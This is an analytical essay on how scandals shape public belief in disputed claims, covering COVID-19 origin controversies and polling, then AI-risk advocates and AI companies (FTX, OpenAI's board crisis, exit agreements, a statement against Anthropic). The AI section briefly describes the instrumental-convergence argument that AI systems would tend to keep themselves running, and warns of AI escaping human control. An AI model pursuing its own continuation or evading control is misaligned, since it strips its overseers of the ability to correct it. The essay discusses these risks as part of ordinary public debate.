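The natural-spillover hypothesis is that SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, passed from bats to people, probably through wild animals sold at the Huanan market in Wuhan, China. The laboratory-accident hypothesis is that the virus escaped from a laboratory, usually taken to be the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses and is about 10 kilometres from the market. In that case, the virus could have been a natural one researchers had collected or one they had altered.

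The best evidence for spillover concerns the market. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies that found the earliest known cases clustered around the market. Michael Worobey, a biologist who worked on them, put the chance of a coincidence at 1 in 10,000. A 2024 study found that the virus and animals susceptible to it had been in the same part of the market. But nobody has found an infected animal there. The scientists also had only incomplete data from the Chinese government, and Worobey's estimate depends on the quality of the record of early cases.

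The journalist Stefan Anderson (2026) sets out the evidence on both sides in *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19*. The virus has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human cells and is absent from all its known close relatives. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and University of North Carolina researchers asked the Pentagon's research agency to fund a project that included inserting such a site into a SARS-like virus. The agency refused. The proposal shows that scientists had thought of the experiment, but there is no evidence that anyone carried it out, or that the institute had a close ancestor of SARS-CoV-2. The nearest known relative came from caves in Laos.

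WHO (2025) reports that its group of 27 independent experts thought the available evidence favoured spillover. China had not given the group hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale, or information about work at the Wuhan laboratories. In *COVID's origins*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, 23 of the experts repeated their conclusion and their uncertainty. American intelligence agencies disagree. The FBI (with moderate confidence) and the CIA (with low confidence) think a research accident is more likely. The White House has presented a laboratory leak as fact since April 2025.

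Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026) reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response, favoured a natural origin while in office but now thinks a lab leak is more likely. As the title suggests, the question is still open and may never be settled.

### What is proved and what is alleged

Virologists in general had something to lose from a finding against the laboratory, because it would probably lead to stricter rules for their own work. EcoHealth had more at stake because it had passed about $600,000 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the Wuhan institute over six years. The NIH provided the money through its infectious-disease institute, which Anthony Fauci directed until 2022.

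| Date | Event | Proved or admitted | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | A letter in *The Lancet* condemns "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin | One of the 27 signers, Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth | That the letter was meant to protect the Wuhan laboratory |
| June 2021 and July 2023 | Private emails and messages behind the "Proximal Origin" paper come out | Some of the authors had privately suspected a laboratory origin | That they published a conclusion they did not believe |
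| January 2025 | The US health department bars EcoHealth from federal funding for five years | The department found that EcoHealth had not properly monitored and reported the Wuhan work | That the work contributed to the pandemic |
| April 2026 | Prosecutors indict David Morens, a former adviser to Fauci | See his plea, below | That he destroyed records and accepted wine as a reward |
| 29 July 2026 | Fauci refuses to answer a Senate committee's questions | He invoked his right to silence more than 100 times | That he lied to Congress and covered up a leak |
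| 18 August 2026 | Morens pleads guilty to one count of conspiracy | He plotted to conceal federal records | That Fauci took part |

"The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020 and concluded that the virus was "not a laboratory construct". According to Fauci's diary, some scientists had told him on 31 January that its mutations "could not have occurred naturally". Senator Rand Paul, who released the diary before the July hearing, treats such entries as signs of a cover-up. According to *Featured Files* (2026), published by Paul's office, about half the scientists on an early call thought the virus looked "constructed". Stefan Anderson replies that the entries are also consistent with scientists considering every possibility in a crisis. Fauci also wrote that there was "not total agreement", and in a later entry he was "almost certain" of a natural origin.

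Scientists often drop a suspicion after a few weeks' analysis. The messages that came out in 2023 are more awkward because they show that one author was still not fully convinced, a month after publication, that the virus had never been cultured in a laboratory. He may still have believed the paper, but readers of *Nature Medicine* would have wanted to know about his doubt. Five years later, four of the paper's authors were still defending a natural origin in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* (Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues, 2025).

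Part of the case against Fauci depends on how "gain-of-function" research is defined. He told Congress that his institute had not funded such research in Wuhan. Neergaard and Swenson (2026), in *Fauci's diary shows he thought Covid could be man-made*, explain that the term can cover any work that enhances a virus, but that Fauci used it only for especially risky experiments on potential pandemic viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longstanding critic of the Wuhan laboratory, says the Wuhan work "unequivocally" qualified. Alina Chan, who has made a careful scientific case for a laboratory origin, disputes the label. In 2024, a Republican-controlled House subcommittee found no evidence linking Fauci to wrongdoing.

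The case against Morens is stronger. The Justice Department's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic* says that he and others agreed in writing to use his personal Gmail account so that their messages would escape freedom of information requests. They were trying to restore a bat coronavirus grant that NIH had terminated over the laboratory allegations. The indictment says that a co-conspirator gave Morens wine, and that Morens suggested earning it with a journal commentary arguing for a natural origin. According to Fortune's *78-year-old ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty* (2026), he had earlier told Congress that he was not trying to evade the law. The judge set his sentencing for 12 November.

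Fauci's silence proves much less. Paul had said publicly that he wanted to put Fauci in jail, and the health secretary had said that inconsistent answers could bring a perjury charge. An innocent man with a cautious lawyer might well have refused to answer. Even Harrison and Sachs, who want an independent inquiry with subpoena power, say in *Open the Files* (2026) that treating silence as proof of guilt misunderstands the Constitution. On 6 August the committee voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt.

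### Polls that asked different questions

Many Americans believe that the virus came from a laboratory, but the exact share depends on what pollsters ask.

| Pollster | What respondents said | Date | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | The virus was most likely created in a lab | March 2020 | 29% |
| Harvard/Politico | The virus came out of a lab | June 2021 | 52% |
| Morning Consult | A leak from a Wuhan lab comes closest to their opinion | 24–26 February 2023 | 44% |
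| Morning Consult | Same question | 3–5 March 2023 | 51% |
| Morning Consult | Same question | 31 March–2 April 2023 | 46% |
| Economist/YouGov | It is definitely or probably true that the virus originated in a lab in China | March 2023 | 66% |
| Economist/YouGov | Same question | May 2025 | 57% |

In March 2023, YouGov's figure was 15 points above Morning Consult's. YouGov asked whether one statement was true, while Morning Consult asked people to choose between explanations or say they did not know. With a gap that large between polls from the same month, subtracting Pew's 29% from YouGov's 57% is meaningless. Pew's word "created" also complicates the comparison, because someone who thought a natural virus had escaped from a freezer could reasonably have chosen a different answer.

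Belief in a laboratory origin fell by 9 points between YouGov's two polls, whose results are comparable with each other. The fall is surprising because, in that time, the "Proximal Origin" messages came out and EcoHealth lost its federal funding, and both events discredited people who had argued for a natural origin.

The 2023 figure may have been unusually high, which would partly explain the later fall. Morning Consult's *COVID-19 Lab Leak Theory Finds Public Backing* (2023) shows that belief in a lab leak rose 7 points after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Energy Department thought a leak was likely, then fell 5 points within a month. Statista dates the YouGov poll to the same period. If the news raised YouGov's figure by a similar amount, most of the later fall was a brief reaction fading.

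That reaction ended even though people had not forgotten the news, which apparently no longer decided their answers. In April, about 48% of Americans said they had heard at least something about the report, roughly the same share as in March.

Politics may account for some of the rest. Between 2023 and 2025, belief in a laboratory origin fell from 53% to 40% among Democrats but only from 85% to 81% among Republicans. The 2023 figures come from an advocacy site, America's New Majority Project's *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*, and the 2025 figures from Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*. The later poll was taken a month after the Trump administration launched its web page on the laboratory leak, and Democrats may have turned against a claim that the president had adopted. Without a poll from just before the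 launch, this is only a guess.

The same 2025 poll measured trust in an institution separately from belief in a claim. Sixty percent of Republicans had little or no trust in what the government says about the virus's origin, yet 81% agreed with the government's position at the time, so at least 41% held both views. They may have been thinking of earlier administrations when they expressed distrust, or they may have formed their opinion independently of the government.

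### What moved belief in 2021

In the first year of the pandemic, most scientists and news organisations dismissed the laboratory hypothesis. Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* (2020) reports that 43% chose a natural origin and 29% a laboratory one. By June 2021, The Week's *Poll* reported that 52% in a Harvard/Politico survey chose a laboratory and 28% an infected animal. The two surveys worded the question differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

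Three possible causes came within a few weeks of each other. In May, scientists publicly called for a proper investigation, and journalists began to treat a leak as a serious possibility. On 26 May, President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to review the evidence. In early June, news organisations published thousands of Fauci's emails, including a warning from January 2020 that parts of the virus might look engineered.

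Robert Blendon, the Harvard professor who designed the poll, said Biden's order had influenced Democrats, 52% of whom chose a laboratory origin. Such an elite cue is plausible because Democrats otherwise had little reason to adopt a theory that Donald Trump had promoted.

A scandal about Fauci explains the Democratic figure less well. A Rasmussen Reports survey on 6 and 7 June, just after the emails came out, found that 46% of likely voters thought Fauci had been untruthful about funding gain-of-function research (Faulkner 2021, *Poll*). The share was 66% among Republicans and 51% among unaffiliated voters. If the three political groups were about equally large, only about a fifth of Democrats agreed. Many Democrats therefore probably came to suspect a laboratory origin without concluding that Fauci had lied.

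They may even have trusted him more than the theory's opponents did. PolitiFact notes that Fauci was among those calling for a deeper investigation in China. Someone who believed him in 2020, when he stressed a natural origin, and in 2021, when he told people to keep an open mind, would have moved towards the laboratory hypothesis because they trusted him, without any scandal.

Blendon had no earlier poll with the same question, so he could not measure how far Democrats had moved. The agreement between the parties may also have depended on how he worded the question. Morning Consult's *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again*, from February 2023, reported that only 32% of Democrats favoured a leak, compared with about two-thirds of Republicans, although the national figures had hardly changed since June 2021. The polls cannot separate the effect of Biden's order from that of the news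 coverage, because most people learned of the order from the news.

### The events of 2026 as a test

None of the pollsters in the table seems to have published a new poll on the virus's origin in 2026. Two other series track trust in officials.

Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans confident that Fauci had given the public trustworthy health information fell from 55% in April to 50% in August. Allowing for sampling error, the true fall could be between almost zero and nearly 10 points, but a real fall is likely because the figure had stayed between 54% and 58% for more than a year. Confidence in the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., barely changed, from 37% to 38%, so people had not lost confidence in everyone who talks about health.

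The hearing is the obvious cause, but other events may also have contributed. After the April interviews ended on the 28th, the public heard about Morens's indictment, a CIA whistleblower's accusation that Fauci had improperly influenced intelligence analyses, a release of declassified documents and the diary. Morens's guilty plea, the only admission of a crime, cannot have contributed because it came the day after the August interviews ended on the 17th.

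Like the survey about Dominic Cummings's lockdown journey, Annenberg's question was about trust, not the virus. A person could have lost confidence in Fauci because he refused to testify and still believe that the virus came from the market.

Rasmussen Reports' *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026) found that in May 2026, 63% of likely voters thought it at least somewhat likely that American officials had helped cover up China's role in the pandemic. The figure was 66% three years earlier, a difference within sampling error. The interviews took place two weeks after Morens's indictment but before the whistleblower's testimony and Fauci's hearing. Suspicion therefore changed little over three years of revelations, perhaps because most people open to the idea already believed it.

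These figures need some caution because Rasmussen Reports leans to the right. In June 2026 it wrote in a commentary that newly declassified evidence about Fauci had confirmed "the suspicions of many". The poll question, which Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) gives in full, is also worded as if China had a role to cover up. But neither problem should much affect the trend if the pollster used the same question and methods both times.

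Voters' opinion of Fauci's honesty also changed little. In June 2021, 46% thought he had not told the truth about gain-of-function funding, and in May 2026, 43% did. Among Republicans, the share fell from 66% to 56% over those five years, while their leaders repeatedly accused him of lying.

### Experts and the public

For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues asked 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists in 47 countries how likely each explanation of the pandemic's origin was. On average, the experts put the probability of natural spillover at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. About one in five put the probability of a non-natural origin at 50% or more. In the 2025 YouGov poll, 57% of American adults thought a laboratory origin was at least probably true.

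The survey has weaknesses. Only 15% of the people invited completed it, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The researchers excluded countries without political freedom, including China, because experts there might have feared retaliation. *Virologists and epidemiologists back natural origin for COVID-19, survey suggests* (Enserink, 2024) reports that 78% of the participants did not know about the 2018 proposal to insert a furin cleavage site, and a third claimed to know a paper that did not exist. Many were evidently relying on other experts, much as laypeople do.

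Self-interest does not explain the experts' answers very well. Virologists stand to lose most from new laboratory rules, but their estimates did not differ reliably from those of epidemiologists. For *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Good Judgment asked more than 50 people with strong forecasting records and no obvious professional stake how the pandemic began. They gave natural spillover a 74% probability. This support is only partly independent, because the forecasters had to read the virologists' research.

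The experts were also less certain than the dispute suggests. Half thought major gaps remained in the research, and only 12% thought no more research was needed. A layperson who heard in 2020 that only conspiracy theorists suspected a laboratory leak, and later learned that specialists gave it a one-in-five chance, had good reason to think someone had overstated the case. That justified lowering confidence in a natural origin from near certainty to 77%, but it didn't justify concluding that the virus leaked.

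### Whether a cover-up is evidence about the virus

Some critics combine the officials' behaviour and the virus's origin in a single argument. Reason's *Should We Blame Fauci for the COVID Pandemic?* argues from Fauci's record and the evidence for a leak that he is probably at least partly responsible for the pandemic. But the officials' behaviour is evidence of a leak only if they would have been more likely to act that way after a leak than after a natural spillover.

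Suppose a woman starts with the experts' average and gives a laboratory accident a probability of 0.21. She then learns that Morens hid his emails. He wanted to rescue a grant and avoid embarrassment, and would have had both motives wherever the virus came from. If she thinks his conduct was 1.2 times as likely after a leak as otherwise, her probability should rise to 0.24, and if she thinks it was twice as likely, to 0.35. To reach 0.50, she would have to think it almost four times as likely. That would make sense if Morens had known what happened in Wuhan and was hiding it, but neither the indictment nor the plea shows that he knew.

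The scandals can also affect her credence by weakening the testimony for a natural origin. She might disregard the *Lancet* letter, Morens's commentary and "Proximal Origin" but keep the market studies. Several scientists who wrote "Proximal Origin" also worked on the market studies, so a strict application of the test would remove those too. But these scientists did not produce the underlying data, which came from Chinese records of early patients and samples that Chinese researchers took at the market. Other scientists can repeat the analysis without trusting the people who first did it.

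They do have to trust the data, and China's secrecy affects that more than anything Morens did. Chinese officials, unlike American ones, may know how the pandemic began. According to Stefan Anderson, they ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy early samples in January 2020, and the Wuhan institute's database of 22,000 wildlife samples had gone offline the previous autumn. Both facts look suspicious, but the authorities also cleared the market's animals without testing them and later withheld details of what traders had sold. A government embarrassed by its wildlife trade might have done that, so the secrecy as a whole does not clearly favour either explanation.

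China's actions weaken one of the arguments for a lab leak. Chan points out that investigators quickly found key evidence of an animal source for two earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS, but that nobody has found the equivalent for COVID-19. This would count heavily against a natural origin if investigators had been free to look for such evidence. But China removed the animals and kept WHO's experts from much of the data, so investigators might have failed to find it even if the virus came from the market.

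## Scandals around AI-risk advocates and AI companies

Samples or documents could in principle settle where COVID-19 came from, because its origin is a past event. AI catastrophic risk concerns a possible future event, in which advanced AI kills very large numbers of people or permanently takes control from humanity. The usual argument is that companies may build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what their makers want. One step in this argument is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. A layperson can follow this reasoning but can't easily judge how likely each step is, so most people rely on somebody else's estimate.

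Academic researchers, non-profit groups and AI companies all vouch for the claim that AI could pose catastrophic risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

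### Effective altruism and FTX

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money or careers, using evidence and reasoning to decide how. It supports charities working on global poverty and factory farming, and it funded much of the early research on AI risk. One of its most famous donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. A jury later convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers. According to *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023), people had expected his FTX Foundation to become one of the movement's biggest funders.

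Stealing from customers has no direct bearing on whether AI is dangerous. It is as if a donor to the toxicologist's laboratory had been arrested for fraud in his own business. The resident might still think that the toxicologist may have poor judgement because she trusted a crook. That is a fair criticism of people who say they are good at foreseeing disasters. But professional investors missed the fraud too, and spotting it does not obviously take the same skills as assessing AI. Under the source model, the scandal justifies at most a small fall in credence.

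Researchers have nonetheless measured the effects of the FTX scandal better than those of any other scandal connected with AI risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, has surveyed both the American public and the movement's members.

### How few people could connect FTX with AI

Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 US adults which of several terms they had heard of. It estimates that 12% of Americans would claim to know of effective altruism, and that 8% would claim to know of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. To check for such false claims, the researchers asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. They estimate that 1–2% of adults knew what it was if answers only had to allude to some of its core ideas, and fewer than 1% did if answers had to refer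 clearly to a core idea or to someone associated with the movement. Surveys in 2022 and 2023 produced estimates between about 1% and 3%.

More Americans knew of the scandal than of effective altruism. In the 2025 survey, 16% had heard of FTX, down from 19% the year before, and 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried. Most of those who had heard of him didn't know the movement existed, so they could not have connected him with it or its views on AI.

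*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 summary, reports that about 99% of people who did know of effective altruism did not mention FTX. Among 233 university students who had encountered the movement, only 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what effective altruism meant or where they had heard of it. However, those questions would not identify a student who heard of effective altruism from a friend and later thought less of it because of FTX.

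After FTX collapsed, Americans who knew of effective altruism still viewed it favourably on the whole, and perhaps more favourably than before. But those who also knew about FTX rated it about 1.5 standard deviations lower (this estimate is very uncertain). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 93% of people who knew only about effective altruism liked it more than the average person who knew about both. In the 2025 survey, among people who met the strict standard, those who had heard of FTX also gave lower ratings, averaging 4.4 compared with 5.6 for those who had not.

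These comparisons don't prove that FTX lowered anyone's opinion. People who follow business news may dislike effective altruism for other reasons, such as its popularity with technology billionaires. A 2024 survey provides a little more direct evidence. Nine respondents mentioned FTX while explaining the movement, and all nine viewed the movement negatively. They made up more than half of the respondents with a negative view.

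All of these ratings measure attitudes toward effective altruism, not beliefs about the danger from AI. Even a strong reaction to FTX would hardly have affected national opinion about AI. If 2% of Americans know what effective altruism is, and FTX led each of them to lower their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the national average would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

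### What insiders stopped trusting

In December 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 members of the effective altruism movement about the FTX scandal. It ran the survey in collaboration with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations the survey asked about. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 31% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

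| Subject of concern | Share of members who agreed |
|---|---|
| The movement's central organisations | 58% |
| The community and its norms | 55% |
| The leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| The movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |

The most engaged members were more concerned than others about the leaders and organisations but less concerned about the principles. They may have been judging the principles separately from the people who promoted them, or protecting an identity they had built their careers around. Their views on the principles also don't show whether they believed the claims about AI risk, since someone can want to do the most good and think that AI is harmless.

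A 2024 survey of the movement comes closer to measuring belief in AI risk. About 70% of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and the average rating was higher than in 2022. AI advanced rapidly in those two years, and some of the most disillusioned members had probably left, so FTX may have done damage despite the rise. But the rise makes a large loss of belief unlikely among those who stayed.

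Behaviour changed more than these opinions did. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, fell by about 70% in 2023, according to *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. By design, the analysis doesn't separate the effects of disillusionment from those of losing FTX's money. A donor's bankruptcy can reduce the number of warnings the public hears without reducing trust in the people who give them.

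Some members also changed how they presented themselves. In a follow-up survey of 398 members, from December 2023 to January 2024, Rethink Priorities found that 31% had stopped referring to effective altruism by name but still promoted its ideas or projects. Their listeners may have heard about AI risk without learning of the speaker's connection to the movement. This keeps the scandal from affecting how listeners judge the claim, but it also hides information about the source that they might reasonably want.

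### Congressional staff and AI researchers

A scandal that most voters ignore could still affect AI policy if it changed the minds of a few hundred officials and scientists. The evidence about these people is mostly anecdotal. The June 2023 summary mentions claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX, but one of its authors suspected that movement members in policy jobs overestimate how much outsiders care.

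Journalists also investigated the movement's influence in Washington. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation associated with effective altruism, funded AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices. These included all three offices that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had enlisted to investigate AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told POLITICO that the network was skewing how policymakers discuss AI safety. VentureBeat found some people deeply worried about billionaires' influence and others who accepted that longer-term risks belong in the debate.

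These reports give people a reason to discount warnings about AI, but no reason to think AI developers are more dangerous. The foundation probably preferred candidates who already took the risk seriously, much as a food company looks for scientists who already like its product. A senator who hears the same warning from three aides funded by the same foundation should therefore give it little more weight than a warning from one aide. But the aides are mostly passing on other people's research, and the senator can ask computer scientists who have never taken the foundation's money. Neither article measured whether anyone in Congress changed their mind.

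Some AI researchers made a similar complaint about a survey of experts by the group AI Impacts, which had received money from Effective Altruism Funds. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they suggested that the effective altruism movement might have influenced how the survey framed its questions about existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns, said its reputation was "deteriorating", though this is one critic's impression. In the 2025 survey, 78% of experts endorsed concern about catastrophic risks, which suggests that such concern was still common. Without results from the same survey before November 2022, nobody can tell whether it had fallen.

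### Nineteen days

National polls can't isolate the effect of FTX's bankruptcy on concern about AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, on 30 November 2022. If a poll had found that concern rose by 10 percentage points between that October and the following spring, FTX might have had no effect, or it might have reduced a rise that would otherwise have been 11 points.

Researchers could measure the effect of Dominic Cummings's lockdown journey by comparing England with Scotland and Wales. The effect of FTX's bankruptcy is harder to isolate, because FTX and ChatGPT both made news around the world and there is no obvious country for comparison. Pollsters could instead compare people who knew of effective altruism before the bankruptcy with everyone else, but a typical sample of 1,000 Americans would include only about 20 such people, and they would be unusually likely to have followed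 the news about ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's board and its exit agreements

An AI company, unlike a charity, often claims both that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the company is handling the danger responsibly. A scandal can make people more worried by weakening their belief in the second claim, even if it also weakens their belief in the first.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Some readers might have concluded that people who worry about AI catastrophe are reckless, because some board members reportedly had links to effective altruism, and others that a board with the power to restrain an AI company could not use that power.

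Suppose the second reader had put the chance that advanced AI will be catastrophic without costly precautions at 0.20, and the chance that developers will neglect those precautions at 0.30, which together gave a 0.06 chance of catastrophe. After the dispute, she trusts AI-risk advocates less and lowers the first estimate to 0.15. She also trusts developers less and raises the second to 0.50, so her overall estimate rises to 0.075. The board's complaint was about honesty and included no new evidence about the technology, so either adjustment could easily be too large.

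The closest thing to a measurement is the follow-up survey of effective altruists, in which 304 members gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the movement. The OpenAI dispute was a very important reason for 4% of them, and FTX was for 13%. They were judging the movement rather than AI risk. Among the public, OpenAI is much better known than FTX, and 62% of Americans had heard of it by early 2025. But only 18% had heard of Altman, so few people are likely to have had a firm opinion about his dismissal.

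In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. Anthropic later dropped similar clauses from its own severance agreements.

This scandal changes what people should infer from silence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a company's AI is dangerous. He thinks a researcher who resigns would speak out with probability 0.5 if it is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't. When the researcher says nothing, his credence should fall to 0.19. If he then learns that an agreement made speaking out only a tenth as likely in either case, the silence is almost no evidence of safety, and his credence should rise to 0.29.

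He has little reason to go above 0.30. Companies in many industries use such agreements to avoid bad publicity, whether or not their products are dangerous. But if a former employee gives up shares to warn the public, the warning deserves extra weight. No published poll seems to have tested whether the revelation changed anyone's belief about AI risk.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Within a week the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

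The main charge against Anthropic is hypocrisy, because it warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones, could escape human control, yet is racing to get there first. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' supporting charges that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic has long defended building what it warns about by arguing that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have cautious developers at the front. If the company sincerely believes this, its conduct is consistent with its warnings, though the argument doesn't explain why it weakened its own commitments.

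The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is. They include Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement's wording is compatible with both views because it attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic and includes no estimate of how likely that outcome is. Soares can object that Anthropic is endangering the world, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can object that the company is using fear to gain power. Some critics go further and call such warnings marketing.

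Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had already criticized Anthropic's weakened pledge. She said that the company had always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current AI does, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Readers might become less worried about catastrophe if they learned of the broken commitment from Khlaaf, but more worried if they learned of it from Soares.

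Someone who believed in AI catastrophe only because Anthropic warned of it has some reason to doubt the warning. But several of the company's fiercest critics, who have no interest in protecting its reputation, give the same warning. The statement is a better reason to doubt that a careful developer is in charge, and that doubt should make people who already take the danger seriously more worried.

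No pollster seems to have measured the statement's effect by early December 2026.

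## Do charges of self-interest lower belief in AI catastrophe?

In the experiments on foot powder and blood-pressure drugs, people believed a scientist's claim less after learning that the scientist had a financial interest. But those scientists were praising a product made by the company that paid them. AI companies warn that their own product could kill everyone, so it is less obvious whether the claim serves their interests.

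### What the companies might gain

Critics of the warnings accuse AI companies of using them for marketing, for fundraising, or to get rules that suit them. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* explains how fear could help sell a technology. If AI is immensely powerful and even dangerous, it seems that only a few companies can build it safely, and investors will want a share of them. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told a panel that the bleak talk was "part fundraising", along with some self-justification, audience-seeking and ego. He was discussing chief executives' gloomy remarks in general, many of which were about jobs, not extinction.

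One charge is that established AI companies exaggerate the danger to win regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or to distract politicians from the harm AI already does. Critics on the left popularised this argument, and Republicans including Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of it.

If any of these charges is right, a company would have reason to warn of catastrophe whether or not it was likely.

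### Why the warnings might be sincere

Much of the technology industry plays down the risk of AI catastrophe. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. These men would have had as much reason as anyone to spread fear of extinction if it helped sell AI.

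A critic can answer that Nvidia and Anthropic have different businesses. Nvidia sells chips to every developer, while Anthropic asks investors and customers to choose it over its competitors because it is more careful. A warning about AI catastrophe might therefore help Anthropic and hurt Nvidia.

Sam Altman's record fits both readings. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023, when OpenAI was a large business, he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. A cynic would say that he used fear to attract donors and idealistic staff, then dropped it when it became inconvenient. But if he dropped it because it was bad for business, then fear is a poor way to sell AI, at least for a company that large.

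The charge that AI companies warn of catastrophe to bring about regulation has a similar weakness. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. A company hoping for burdensome rules would have welcomed the bill. Their opposition doesn't rule out self-interest, though, because a company that wanted only a reputation for caution might have warned about the danger in general while opposing every specific law.

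The warnings have also hurt the companies. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that by September 2026 the companies were "in full panic" about the public's dislike of AI. This is good evidence that fear doesn't help sell chatbots to the public. It is weaker evidence about fundraising, because a message that alarms voters might still impress investors and large corporate customers.

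### Two readings of the same warning

In the source model, *a* is how likely an unreliable source is to make the claim anyway. Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing should set *a* close to 1, while someone who thinks no seller gains by calling its product lethal should set it close to 0.

The table shows how much this matters for a woman who puts the probability of a serious danger from AI at 0.30 before she hears a company warn of it.

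| Her view of the company's motive | *a* | Credence if she gives the company a 0.5 chance of being reliable | Credence if she gives it a 0.2 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings attract money | 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| She can't decide, and gives the other two views equal weight | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Warnings drive customers away | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Her view of the company's motive can matter more than her trust in the company. A warning from a company she distrusts raises her credence to 0.60 if it seems to go against the company's interest. The same warning from a company she trusts more raises it only to 0.46 if it seems good for business. Even if she is certain the warnings are marketing, she has no reason to go below her prior of 0.30.

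The right value of *a* also depends on what the company admits. A company could promote its technology by saying that it may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, but not by saying that the company doesn't know how to control it.

### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him. Hubinger put the probability of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

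Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Many readers thought Hubinger had made a disastrous public-relations mistake, and others thought Anthropic was using fear to market itself to investors.

His estimate was not new or unusual. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. A year earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. People who had held such views for years did not invent them for the listing, though they could have chosen when to repeat them.

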